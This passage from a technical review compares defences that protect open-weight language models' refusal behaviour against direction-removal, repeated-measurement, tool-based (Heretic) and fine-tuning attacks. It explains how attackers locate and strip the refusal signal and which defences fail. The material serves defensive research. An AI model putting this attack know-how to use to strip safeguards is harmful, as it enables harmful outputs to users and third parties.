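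Changing the system in response to attacks looks more promising than changing it at random. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that flags requests unlike those in its training data and then learns from them. Existing filters stopped as few as 12% of attacks of an unfamiliar kind. AdaptiveGuard recognised 96% of them as unfamiliar and, after a median of two updates, stopped them all. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a system that builds up a memory of safety rules from attempted attacks and uses it to guide later replies, without changing the model's weights. Both are examples of what Cho and colleagues call event-driven movement, and both depend on noticing the attack. AdaptiveGuard was tested on ten published attack methods, so its results are weak evidence of how it would handle an attacker who studies the filter and writes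 requests that resemble its training data.

None of this protects a downloaded or stolen copy, because whoever runs it chooses the temperature, the seed and the system prompt.

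## Moving the refusal signal to random places in the weights

Among published defences for open-weight models, AMRA (Truong, August 2026) comes closest to randomising refusal itself. It swaps the activations that carry refusal for random aliases, requires no training and does not slow the model down. Truong argues that earlier defences strengthen refusal but leave the refusal direction just as easy to measure.

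### How AMRA replaces the signal

In each layer of a model, two weight matrices write to the residual stream, one for the attention output and one for the MLP output. Attention and the MLP also have matrices that read from the stream, and a final matrix reads it to produce token probabilities.

AMRA's first step is to find the layers that matter for refusal. Truong measures a refusal direction in each layer, suppresses it in that layer alone, and checks how many harmful test requests the model then answers. An automated search over settings chose the final range, which is every layer after the first nine (23 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B and 33 of the 42 in Gemma-2-9B).

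The next step changes the writers. For each one, AMRA compares the outputs for harmful and harmless prompts and finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the difference. These directions form the rows of a matrix R. AMRA then fills a second matrix A, of the same shape, with random numbers that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε. The rows of A are the aliases. The writer W becomes

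W̃ = W + (A − R)ᵀ R W

Here RW measures how much of each refusal direction the writer is about to add to the stream. The formula takes that amount out and puts the same amount back along the alias. With a single refusal direction r, a single alias a and an original output y, it comes to

new output = y − (r·y) r + (r·y) a

where r·y is the amount of r in y. An output with none of r in it stays the same, and an output made up entirely of r turns entirely into a.

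AMRA moves each piece of the refusal signal and makes it somewhat stronger, even though Truong describes the aliases as low-variance. An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at the chosen ε of 0.025 an alias has a typical length of 0.025 × √4,096 = 1.6, compared with 1 for the direction it replaces. AMRA also adds noise, because most outputs contain a little of the refusal directions even when a request is harmless.

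AMRA centres the activations on their mean before comparing them, but the paper does not specify which mean. If it centres harmful and harmless prompts separately, it removes the difference between their averages, which the usual attack measures. The directions in R might then only partly match the refusal direction.

The last step corrects the readers, which would otherwise not treat an alias as a reason to refuse. AMRA runs sample prompts through the model with and without the altered writers. It collects the clean activations in a matrix X_c and the altered ones in X_p, with one row per prompt. Each reader F then becomes

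F_new = F + F M, where M = (X_c − X_p)ᵀ U Σ⁻¹ Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from decomposing X_p into its strongest patterns of variation. M uses those patterns to restore what the altered writers removed, so that F_new gives roughly the same result on the altered stream as F gave on the clean one. The correction misses changes outside these patterns, so some of the noise still affects the readers. The Llama version replaces one direction per writer and corrects for 8 patterns, and the Gemma version replaces 4 directions and corrects for 16 patterns.

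### Higher refusal scores at a cost

Truong measured the refusal direction again on each defended model and then removed it in the standard way. The table gives refusal scores, where higher means more refusal.

| Model | Defence | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 10.03 | 5.69 |
| Llama-3-8B | AMRA | 10.24 | 7.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 7.12 | −16.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AMRA | 7.20 | −1.31 |

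AMRA cut the loss of refusal from 4.3 points to 2.4 on Llama and from 23.1 to 8.5 on Gemma. Truong acknowledges that the attack still partly succeeds on Gemma.

The scores seem to be the log-odds that a reply opens with a refusal, the measure Arditi and colleagues used. If so, a score of −1.31 corresponds to refusing about 21% of the time. The Llama result would then be less impressive, because 5.69 would mean that the undefended model still refused more than 99% of the time after the attack. Truong's attack on Llama may have been weak, since an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 85.1% of harmful requests when Muhamed and colleagues attacked it.

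Truong also reports that models with AMRA answered only 1% of harmful test requests. But undefended models answered only 2%, so these figures almost certainly describe the models before the attack. The paper doesn't give the most important figure, which is the share of harmful requests the models answered after the attack.

AMRA lowered Llama's accuracy only slightly, from 70.2% to 68.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and by about a third of a point on MMLU. Gemma's accuracy fell more, from 56.2% to 33.6% on GSM8K and from 74.1% to 69.3% on MMLU. Gemma also became worse at predicting ordinary text, needing 18% more bits per byte. Truong attributes this damage to replacing four directions per writer instead of one.

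The comparison with other methods on Gemma suggests another reason for caution. AlphaSteer and CAST steer activations while the model runs, Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own harmful activations, and Surgical aims to reduce unnecessary refusals.

| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Refusal score after attack | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer | 0.88 | 16.8% |
| AMRA | −1.31 | 33.6% |
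| CAST | −12.40 | 50.8% |
| none | −16.01 | 56.2% |
| Circuit Breakers | −16.02 | 56.2% |
| Surgical | −18.04 | 67.6% |

The more refusal a method preserved, the worse the model did at mathematics. Six results are too few to establish a cause, but part of AMRA's gain on Gemma may have come from general damage to the model. Llama doesn't fit this pattern, because AMRA had the best refusal score there and the model lost little accuracy.

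Truong used only one kind of attack and names this as the main limitation, since a more sophisticated way of measuring the signal might defeat the aliases. AMRA's settings were chosen by an automated search, partly based on how well refusal survived an attack, which probably makes the results look better than they should. Although the aliases are random, the paper does not report how much the results vary from one random draw to another.

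### The retest on seven models

Brugere and colleagues published an independent test of AMRA in November 2026. Truong had not released code, so they rebuilt the defence from the paper. Their version replaces two directions per writer on most models, while Truong's Llama version replaced one, which may have made theirs more damaging. They made three versions of each defended model with different random seeds and tested them with five attacks. Four change the weights, and the fifth needs only control over how the reply begins.

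On Qwen2.5-7B, harm after attack was 0.04 to 0.12 with AMRA, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 to 0.85 for the undefended model. AMRA did slightly worse than the undefended model against the attack that controls the start of the reply, scoring 0.117 compared with 0.101. Only 54% of the defended model's replies were coherent and only 53% addressed the question, so much of the apparent protection was broken output. The defended model also refused 33% of harmless requests, up from 5%, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 78% to 66%.

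The three versions also differed greatly. Their combined score, which penalises both harm and broken output, averaged 0.416 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.197. The undefended model scored higher, at 0.471. Some versions must have been far more usable than others, so a developer using AMRA would have to test each random draw before releasing it.

Results on the other models show how closely low harm went with broken text. The harm figures below are averages over the five attacks.

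| Model | Harm, no defence | Harm, AMRA | Coherent replies, AMRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.12 | 66% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.46 | 0.01 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.06 | 54% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.45 | 0.01 | 35% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.28 | 0.01 | 19% |

Harm fell below 0.2 only on models where about a third or more of the replies were incoherent. When asked how to make a replica document for a prank, the defended OLMo-2-1B introduced a document, numbered it 001, and then repeated the number. On the two models that stayed coherent, average harm fell by roughly a quarter on one and a third on the other, but the strongest attack still reached 0.73 on Mistral and 0.53 on Llama. Brugere and colleagues could not apply AMRA to an eighth model, Phi-4, because Phi-4 merges matrices that AMRA edits separately.

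The best evidence for AMRA comes from a search over 100 combinations of settings on Qwen2.5-7B. The best combination kept harm at or below 0.025 under all five attacks. The search used only two of those attacks to choose settings, so tuning alone doesn't explain the low harm under the other three. Broken output alone can't easily explain it either, since 88% of the replies were coherent. But this was a single random draw and the best result of a long search, and the model still refused about 17% of harmless requests and lost 8 points on MMLU. AMRA can probably protect refusal against these attacks on some models, but few developers would accept these side effects.

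None of this helps against an attacker who fine-tunes the model, which doesn't require knowing where the refusal signal is. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.716 with AMRA and 0.727 without it.

### Rotations, shears and random decoys

While developing DDO, Muhamed and colleagues also tested simpler ways of moving the signal on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One rotated the refusal direction by 60 degrees towards a perpendicular direction. An attacker who measured the signal again still succeeded on 68% of harmful requests.

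A second design used a shear, which leaves the refusal signal in place but adds other signals in fixed proportion to it:

new activation = x + (r·x)(c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …)

The directions u₁, u₂ and so on are at right angles to r, and the constants c₁, c₂ and so on set the strength of each. The attack succeeded 92% of the time. A third design learned to push the activations of harmful requests towards random targets, and the attack succeeded against it 86% of the time.

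These three figures come from a single automated judge, which scored the attack as succeeding 73% of the time on the undefended model. Rotation therefore lowered the success rate by about five points, and the other two designs apparently raised it. Even the five-point reduction may not be reliable, because the attack succeeded 77% of the time against rotation on the same model in a separate comparison, where an automated search chose the settings for each design.

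Random decoys did a little better. They use spare MLP neurons to write large extra signals in random directions whenever the refusal signal is strong. Averaged over three judges and four versions of the attack, they reduced attack success from 85.1% to 72.3%, whereas decoys with optimised directions reduced it to 1.8%. Results also varied widely by model. After a search for good settings, attack success with random decoys was 2% on Yi-1.5-9B but 53% on GLM-4-9B.

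Muhamed and colleagues also tried to spread refusal over several random directions. They dropped one design, which used eight directions, because it did poorly in early tests. Another design made each attention head respond to a slightly different rotation of the refusal direction. With this design, the attack succeeded between 32 and 66% of the time on four models. On three others, Yi-1.5-9B, Gemma-2-9B and GLM-4-9B, the design broke text generation.

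Rotation and three other designs broke the same three models. The test for broken models was lenient, since it used only ten harmless prompts and rejected replies that were empty, very short or highly repetitive. A rotation shouldn't damage a model if every reader compensates for it exactly. But Muhamed and colleagues describe changing only the writers, so the readers probably received signals they couldn't use. AMRA corrects its readers only approximately, and it often broke models too.

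### Why measuring again finds the signal

Rotations, shears and AMRA's change to each writer are all linear, so a matrix can describe each of them. If M now stands for that matrix and d for the original difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations, the signal moves from d to Md. An attacker who measures the defended model gets Md, so measuring again works on all of these changes, just as it does on a secret rotation.

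A small example shows how much depends on measuring again. Suppose the refusal signal is one unit long and points along the first of two axes, so d = (1, 0). Rotating it by 60 degrees gives

M d = (0.5, 0.87)

Removing the old direction, (1, 0), leaves 0.87 of the signal in place, but an attacker who measures again finds the new direction, (0.5, 0.87), and can remove the whole signal.

A shear fails for a similar reason. It turns d = (1, 0) into (1, c), where c is the strength of the added decoy signal. However large c is, the refusal and decoy signals rise and fall in proportion, so they act as one signal in one direction. Removing that direction removes both. Random decoys partly avoid this because they respond nonlinearly. When the refusal signal doubles, the decoy signal more than doubles, so their ratio changes.

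AMRA's change to a single writer has the same weakness as a rotation. With one direction and one alias, the matrix is M = I + (a − r)rᵀ, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. Applied to r, it gives

M r = r + (a − r) = a

so the attacker's new measurement of that writer's output would point to the alias.

The equation covers only part of AMRA, because AMRA changes each writer separately. If it draws a new alias for each writer, as the method seems to imply, Llama-3-8B has 46 aliases across 23 layers. The refusal signal in the stream would then be a mixture that changes from layer to layer, and no single direction would capture it everywhere. That could explain why refusal partly survived when Truong removed one direction, and why the gain was limited. Noise from the aliases may also have made the measurement less accurate. Neither paper tested these explanations separately.

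If the mixture is the reason, the protection comes from spreading refusal over many directions, and choosing them at random adds little. A developer could presumably get the same benefit from 46 fixed, publicly known aliases, as long as their directions differed enough.

Moving the refusal signal adds little work for an attacker who is willing to measure it again. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that one new measurement on Llama-3-8B takes 256 prompts and about 30 seconds on a single GPU.

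## Decoy signals that mislead the attacker's measurement

If an attacker can find a moved signal by measuring again, a defender might try to make the measurement wrong. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) (Muhamed and colleagues, September 2026) plants a decoy signal so large that the attacker measures it instead of refusal. Russinovich's Fool's Gold also deceives the attacker, but by giving false answers after the attacker has removed refusal.

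DDO misleads an attacker who measures the refusal direction on the defended model, but it leaves refusal where it was, so a direction measured before the defence was added would still be correct. A rotation does almost the reverse, because it makes any direction the attacker already has outdated but doesn't stop them from measuring the new one.

### How DDO builds its decoy

An MLP contains thousands of neurons. In most current open models, each neuron reads the stream through two sets of reading weights, multiplies the results, and adds a pattern determined by its single set of writing weights. DDO takes over the neurons with the smallest writing weights, because the model depends on them least. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the basic version uses one neuron in each of layers 6 to 14.

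DDO points both readers at the refusal direction and the writer in a direction at right angles to it. If a is the amount of refusal signal that the neuron reads, it writes

decoy = s × g(a) × u, where g(a) = βa² × σ(βa)

Here u is the decoy's direction, s sets its strength, and β sets how sharply the gate g opens. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 for large negative inputs to 1 for large positive ones. With β = 1.3, the value for Llama-3, the gate gives these results for some illustrative values of a.

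| Refusal signal a | −2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate g(a) | 0.36 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 20.7 |

The decoy is therefore large for a request with a strong refusal signal and very small for one with a negative signal. Doubling the signal from 2 to 4 multiplies the decoy by about 4.3, whereas a shear would only double it.

An attacker who compares average activations on harmful and harmless requests mostly measures the decoy. If the decoy is ten times as strong as refusal, the measured difference is (1, 10), with refusal on the first axis and the decoy on the second. The cosine between this difference and the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two are nearly at right angles.

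### Training, placement and cost

The decoy directions start out random. Training then adjusts them on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, while the model's original weights stay fixed. Four penalties, or losses, guide it:

- The refusal loss penalises the model for failing to refuse harmful prompts.
- The retention loss penalises changes to its predictions on harmless prompts.
- The confusion loss simulates an attack on the current version of the model and penalises any effect on the output.
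- The first-word loss penalises the model if, on a harmful prompt, it favours an opening such as "Sure" over one such as "Sorry".

The last of these losses keeps the model from beginning with agreement and changing to a refusal mid-sentence, which would satisfy the other losses but make full compliance more likely.

After each training step, DDO makes the decoys perpendicular to the refusal direction again. The finished decoys are ordinary weights, so they don't slow the model down. Muhamed and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In this table, "harmless answers" means full answers to XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound alarming.

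| Version | Attack success | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.1% | 94.8% |
| Random decoys, no training | 72.3% | 99.6% |
| No confusion loss | 43.2% | 82.0% |
| No first-word loss | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| No retention loss | 22.4% | 86.4% |
| Decoy added to the neuron's old weights | 16.5% | 82.8% |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Full DDO | 1.8% | 91.6% |

Training contributed most of the protection. Choosing which neurons to edit had less effect on security but mattered a good deal to ordinary users, because editing random neurons made the model refuse or hedge on about a fifth of the harmless questions.

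The placement of the decoys also matters. Muhamed and colleagues first look for individual layers where suppressing the signal is enough to noticeably reduce refusal. They recommend starting the decoys at or before these layers, so that the decoys reach the attacker's measurement without disturbing refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, decoys within these layers cut ordinary refusal from 93% to 68%, while decoys placed earlier left it at 93%.

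For one choice of settings, DDO takes about two minutes to run on a single A100 GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the rival defences that retrain the model. The automated search for DDO's settings took 30 runs for each main model, or about an hour of computing, not counting evaluation. The rivals also needed several runs each, so DDO still takes far less computing time.

### How strong the decoy has to be

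Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the refusal signal an attacker can pick up by mistake. The attacker in the theorem measures once and removes the k strongest directions found. The bound is

overlap ≤ ρ_R ÷ (σ_k − ρ)

The overlap is 0 when every direction the attacker removes is at right angles to refusal, and 1 when the removed directions include a refusal direction exactly. The decoys may vary across prompts in several independent patterns, called modes, and σ_k is the strength of the k-th strongest mode. ρ is the strength of everything in the measurement except the decoys, and ρ_R is the strength of the part of this remainder that lies along refusal.

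The decoys must be at right angles to refusal and to one another, so they add nothing along the refusal direction and only ρ_R remains in the numerator of the bound. The rest of the measurement can weaken the k-th decoy mode by at most ρ, which gives the denominator. The bound applies only when σ_k is greater than ρ.

A defender can't make every mode as strong as they like, because large decoys disturb the model. If the total decoy energy is at most B², where energy is the sum of the squared strengths, then

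σ_k ≤ B ÷ √k

The defender reaches this limit by dividing the energy equally among k modes. Suppose B = 10, ρ = 2 and ρ_R = 1. With a single mode, the bound is 1 ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.125, so the attacker's direction is at least about 83 degrees from refusal. With four modes, each has a strength of 10 ÷ √4 = 5, and the bound rises to 1 ÷ (5 − 2) ≈ 0.33.

| Modes sharing the energy | Strength of each | Bound on overlap |
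|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 2, so no limit |

A single strong mode gives the best protection against an attacker who removes one direction. But if the attacker removes two, σ₂ is zero and the theorem guarantees no protection. Four modes give a weaker guarantee that holds when the attacker removes up to four directions.

The theorem covers one layer, one position in the text and one fixed measurement. It gives no guarantee against repeated measurement, because each removal changes what the attacker measures next. In practice, the decoys are at right angles only to the refusal direction that DDO measured, and refusal may depend on other directions too.

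A larger gap is that a small overlap does not by itself protect refusal. A shear with a decoy ten times as strong as refusal also gives a cosine of about 0.1, yet it failed because its two signals rise and fall together. Muhamed and colleagues link overlap to attack success by assuming that the rise in harmful answers is at most a constant times the overlap. They call this a modelling assumption, and the shear's failure suggests that it can fail badly.

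DDO's curved gate avoids the shear's fixed proportion, and the confusion loss directly rewards decoys that survive a simulated attack. Random decoys have the same gate and start at the same right angles, but they had little effect on Llama-3. The results are therefore probably due more to the training than to the geometry in the theorem.

### One measurement and eight

Against an attacker who measures once, DDO cut attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 85.1% to 1.8%, averaged over two sets of harmful requests, two versions of the attack and three automated judges. Measuring the signal with more prompts didn't help the attacker. With anywhere from 32 to 1,024 prompts of each kind, success stayed between 6 and 12% according to one judge, with no upward trend. The decoy evidently makes the measurement consistently wrong, so averaging over more prompts doesn't correct it.

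Heretic's automated search did better, succeeding on 18% of requests, compared with 88.7% on the undefended model. Circuit Breakers allowed 24%, and RepBend, which retrains a model to reshape its activations on harmful requests, only 1.3%. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that full training spreads refusal across many weights, whereas DDO's few edits are easier to get around.

In their hardest test, Muhamed and colleagues allowed the attacker up to eight rounds of measurement and removal against a version of DDO with eight varied groups of decoys. Attack success was zero after the first round, 28% after the third and 65% after the fifth. RepBend, the best of the trained defences, peaked at 58%. These rates come from one judge. Under the same judge, the rate for the undefended model was 73%, so this version of DDO was at worst only eight points better than no defence. A separately tuned version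 of DDO reached 75%.

Cho and colleagues expected this pattern of decoys in general, which lose their value once the attacker gets past them. The eight rounds take about two minutes each, or 15 to 20 minutes in total. The process is automatic and requires no machine learning expertise.

The attack lowers the model's quality more when DDO is in place, though. Muhamed and colleagues scored the attacked models on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10. The model with DDO fell from 7.67 before the attack to 6.17 when the attack's success rate peaked at 65%. On the undefended model, the attack reached 73% in the first round, and the score fell only from 7.89 to 7.47. The next table uses their round-by-round results to show the attacker's highest success rate at a given minimum quality. ReFAT is a defence that trains the model to refuse even while its refusal direction is suppressed.

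| Defence | Any quality | At least 6 | At least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Circuit Breakers | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| DDO, separately tuned | 75% | 52% | 31% |
| DDO, eight groups | 65% | 65% | 28% |
| ReFAT | 60% | never reached | never reached |
| RepBend | 58% | 58% | 43% |

DDO looks much better if attackers insist on a good model. The cut-offs of 6 and 7 are arbitrary, and the scores are somewhat noisy, since DDO's score rose to 7.96 after the first round. Still, the last column suggests that the headline comparison of 65% with 58% understates how well DDO works.

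It may understate ReFAT's merits even more. No attacked version of that model scored above 4.4. The attack causes this collapse and leaves the attacker with a poor model, though Muhamed and colleagues treat the collapse as a weakness of the defence. ReFAT's real drawback is its effect on ordinary users, since it fully answered only 60.4% of the harmless XSTest questions before any attack.

DDO's side effects on Llama-3 were modest. The basic version answered 91.6% of those harmless questions in full, down from 94.8%, and lost 1.3 points on MMLU and half a point on MT-Bench. An extra step, which removes a direction linked to needless refusals, raised the share of harmless questions answered to 99.2%. With this step, attack success after one measurement stayed at 1.0%, but Heretic's success rate rose from 18% to 22.3%. The version with eight groups lost 3.4 points on MMLU.

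### Results on six model families

DDO kept attack success below 10% on all six main models when the attacker measured once.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DDO | Harmless answers, before and after DDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1% | 1.8% | 94.8%, 91.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 5.0% | 98.0%, 93.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 8.0% | 94.8%, 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 0.0% | 80.4%, 83.2% |
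| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 0.0% | 94.0%, 92.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 2.0% | 96.8%, 90.8% |

The defence also held attack success to between 1 and 8% on seven further models with 7 to 24 billion weights, according to one judge. That is unusually consistent for a defence of this kind, given that rotation broke three of the main models. But Muhamed and colleagues ran Heretic and the repeated measurements only on Llama-3, so the table does not show how the other models would withstand a persistent attacker.

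Some of the averages should also be read with caution. On Qwen3-8B, one version of the attack succeeded 35% of the time according to one judge, even with the decoys placed early, well above the 8% average in the table. On Mistral-7B, the share of harmful requests that drew a recognisable refusal phrase fell from 58% to 18% when DDO was added, even without an attack. Yet in a separate test, the judges counted only 5.7% of direct harmful requests as answered. Many replies were apparently neither clear refusals nor harmful answers, so the perfect score on Mistral may partly reflect evasive replies.

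A developer also has to tune DDO to each model. DDO can either overwrite the chosen neurons' weights or add the decoy to them, and neither option is always better. On GLM-4-9B, attack success was 2% with overwriting and 48% with adding, while on Mistral it was 42% with overwriting and 0% with adding. Muhamed and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting which would work, so they tried both on each model.

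### Strong decoys or varied ones

In the basic version, every decoy neuron reads the same refusal signal, so all the decoys grow and shrink together. Adding more decoys strengthens this one mode without creating new ones. To vary the decoys, DDO can divide the neurons into groups that each read their own slightly and randomly altered version of the refusal direction.

With a single reader on Llama-3, the strongest mode measured 158.8 and the second 0.17, a ratio of 934 to 1. With four varied readers, they measured 82.6 and 5.59, a ratio of about 15 to 1. The decoys became more varied, as intended, but they were still far from the equal division that is ideal under the theorem, and the strongest mode lost about half its strength.

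Using more groups was expected to weaken protection against an attacker who removes one direction and strengthen it against one who removes many. The expected weakening mostly appeared. The success rate of attacks that remove one direction rose from 10% with one group to 21% with two and 27% with four, but fell back to 14% with eight.

The evidence for the second half is thin. When the attacker removed 16 directions, the attack succeeded 5% of the time with one group and 2% with two or more. Muhamed and colleagues used 100 to 159 prompts in their attack tests, so the three-point gap amounts to three to five prompts. In a separate test of DDO with a single reader, an attacker who removed 16 directions succeeded 39% of the time, and one who removed 32 succeeded 79%, about the same as with no defence. The paper doesn't explain why one test gave 5% and the other 39%. A developer who expects attackers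 to remove many directions therefore has little firm guidance on how varied to make the decoys.

### Attackers that DDO leaves out

DDO relies even more than a defence that moves refusal on the attacker having no undefended copy of the model, because DDO leaves the real signal in its original place, where anyone with such a copy can measure it.

DDO's threat model also excludes fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model protected by each of seven other defences. After 100 steps on harmful examples, every version was within 0.07 of the undefended model on a harm scale from 0 to 1. They didn't test DDO, which came out after their experiments, but nothing in its design suggests it would do much better, since it targets the attacker's measurement and fine-tuning doesn't depend on that measurement.

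An attacker without a clean twin might instead look for the edited neurons and switch them off. Muhamed and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on Llama-3, and attack success reached at most 17%, compared with 80% for the undefended model. The decoy seems to hinder this search too, because the attacker's wrong idea of where refusal lies makes the edited neurons harder to spot. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that the default edits leave a trace in the weights that a detector could look for. They propose a way to disguise the trace but didn't use it in any of the models they tested.

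Newer removal methods may be a greater concern. DDO trains its decoys against an attacker who compares average activations, but Brugere and colleagues describe several methods that use the full distribution of harmful and harmless activations. The tests with many directions partly resemble these methods, and they gave some of DDO's worst results.

### A bait in one layer and a repair in the next

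In *Bait-and-Recover* (2026), Gao, Xie and colleagues also try to distort the attacker's measurement, but they remove the distortion before it affects the reply. They add a small set of extra weights, the bait, to one layer. The bait writes against the refusal signal, so an attacker who reads the stream after that layer measures a distorted signal. More extra weights in the next layer then undo the change.

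The bait also writes a tag, a second signal away from the refusal direction, to help the next layer make the repair. This arrangement covers layers from the middle of the model towards the end, such as layers 14 to 34 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B. Training handles alternate layers in two passes, and the extra weights merge into the model when training ends.

The bait's training aims to lower the ratio

separability = (distance between the two averages)² ÷ (spread of harmful activations + spread of harmless activations)

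where the two averages are those for harmful and harmless prompts. A low ratio means that the two kinds of prompt look alike in the stream. The repair has a different goal, which is to bring the stream after the next layer close to its original state. Gao and colleagues train the two parts separately, because otherwise the repair would teach the bait to disappear. The bait must also change the stream by a minimum amount, about a fifth of its size.

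In Qwen3-4B, each layer's bait reduced separability by about 25 to 46%, while the next layer kept at least 83% of the separability. The bait therefore weakened the refusal signal where the attacker looked but did not remove it.

Gao and colleagues tested the defence with Heretic on four models. They limited how far each edit could change the model's predictions on harmless prompts, to exclude attacks that succeed only by badly damaging the model. The table gives the lowest refusal rate found within their main limit in 200 attempts per search, so a higher rate is better for the defender.

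| Model | No defence | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 82% |
| Average | 16.25% | 71.75% |

When edits could change the model ten times as much, the average refusal rate was 54% with the defence and 3.75% without it. Qwen3-8B did worst with the defence, refusing only 33% of requests.

The defence sometimes helped the attacker. Heretic can use one direction for the whole model or a separate one for each layer. On both Qwen models, the layer-by-layer search worked better against the defended version at the main limit. After this search, Qwen3-8B refused 88% of requests with the defence and 99% without it. The defence still made the attacker's best option worse overall, because it weakened the single-direction search far more than it helped the layer-by-layer one. At limits between 30 and 75% of the main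 one, the defended Qwen3-4B was easier to attack even by the best method, refusing 78% of requests instead of 97%. At the tightest limits, the defence made no difference to that model.

General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on a revised version of MMLU fell by 0.1 points on average, and the largest drop on an instruction-following test was 3.9 points, on the smallest model. Gao and colleagues did not report how often the models refused harmless requests, so some of the extra refusals could be mistakes that these tests don't measure.

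These results can't be fairly compared with DDO's, because DDO was tested against Heretic on a different model and without the same limit on changes. The studies differ more in the attackers they considered. Gao and colleagues tested only Heretic's standard way of measuring the signal, with no attacker who adapts to the bait, and they acknowledge that fine-tuning could still overwrite refusal. DDO also held up well against standard attacks, but attackers who measured repeatedly or removed 32 directions at once succeeded almost as often as they did with no defence. Until someone tests the bait against similar attacks, the 71.75% result is best read as protection against people who run a public tool unmodified.

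## Backup refusal routes and refusal without a measurable signal

Aliases, rotations and decoys all depend on the attacker failing to find the refusal signal, and an attacker who keeps measuring often finds it. Other defences assume the attacker will find the signal, so they don't rely on keeping its location secret. Some train the model to keep refusing after it loses the signal. INSEP, a defence from J.P. Morgan, tries to leave so little difference between harmful and harmless requests that the attacker learns almost nothing by measuring it.

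### Training a second route

*Moving the Safety Barrier* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes dynamic routing adaptive alignment (DRAA), which protects individual MLP neurons rather than a direction in the residual stream. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had suggested that safety depends mostly on a small share of neurons, since intervening on about 5% of them restored 90% of a model's safety performance. Li and colleagues worried that an attacker could disable such neurons, and that ordinary safety training may keep strengthening the same ones.

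DRAA first finds the neurons that respond much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. Li and colleagues call these neurons the safety route, which runs through many layers. DRAA then switches off the whole route and gives the model harmful prompts. It keeps only the prompts that the intact model refused and the altered model answered. Each remaining prompt gives a pair of replies, with the refusal marked as better and the harmful answer as worse.

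The last step trains the model on these pairs, mixed with 500 general examples of safe and unsafe replies. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method with the loss

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the better reply − gain of the worse reply))

A reply's gain is the rise in its log-probability since training began, and β is 0.1. The function σ is the same as in DDO's gate. Both gains start at zero, where σ equals 0.5, so the loss starts at −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the refusal's log-probability rises by 5 and the harmful answer's falls by 5, the gains differ by 10, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × 10), or about 0.31.

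Ordinary DPO could lower this loss by strengthening the neurons already on the route. DRAA prevents that by freezing their weights, so training has to lower the loss by changing the rest of the model. DRAA turns the route off only while collecting the failures, and leaves it on during training and after release.

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the improvement must survive the loss of the route. They treat the model's preference for refusing as a sum:

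preference = part from the route + part from the rest of the model

If training can't change the first part, any gain must come from the second part, which remains when the route is gone. But a neuron's activity can still change when its weights are locked, because training can change the earlier layers that feed it. Training could still make some use of the old route, and only experiments can show how much.

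### Disabling the neurons

Li and colleagues tested DRAA on 313 harmful prompts against an attacker who disables about 3,700 neurons, around 0.7% of the MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. The attacker located the target neurons again in each trained model, which is a much fairer test than reusing the neurons that DRAA had locked. The table shows how many prompts each attacked model answered harmfully.

| Model | No defence | Ordinary safety training | SafeNeuron | DRAA |
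|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 248 | 175 | 137 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 252 | 203 | 151 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 210 | 131 | 114 | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 176 | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| Gemma-7B | 62 | 23 | 23 | 9 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 128 | 69 | 22 |

SafeNeuron, an earlier defence, also locks the safety neurons and trains the rest of the model, but it uses general safety examples instead of failures caused by losing the route. The comparison suggests that these failures are valuable training data. A separate test on an 8-billion-weight Llama model also suggests this. The attack succeeded on 70.6% of prompts with no defence, 21.1% after preference training without the lock, 23.6% with a simple freeze of the route, and 3.5% with the full method.

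DRAA training takes about 13 minutes, and the finished model runs at its normal speed. Refusal of harmless requests rose only from 4.0 to 4.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 73.6 to 81.9%, which is surprising for safety training. These figures are for the intact model, though. Li and colleagues had people check the safety verdicts in ambiguous cases, but they didn't measure how coherent the replies were after the attack, so incoherent replies may account for some of the low counts.

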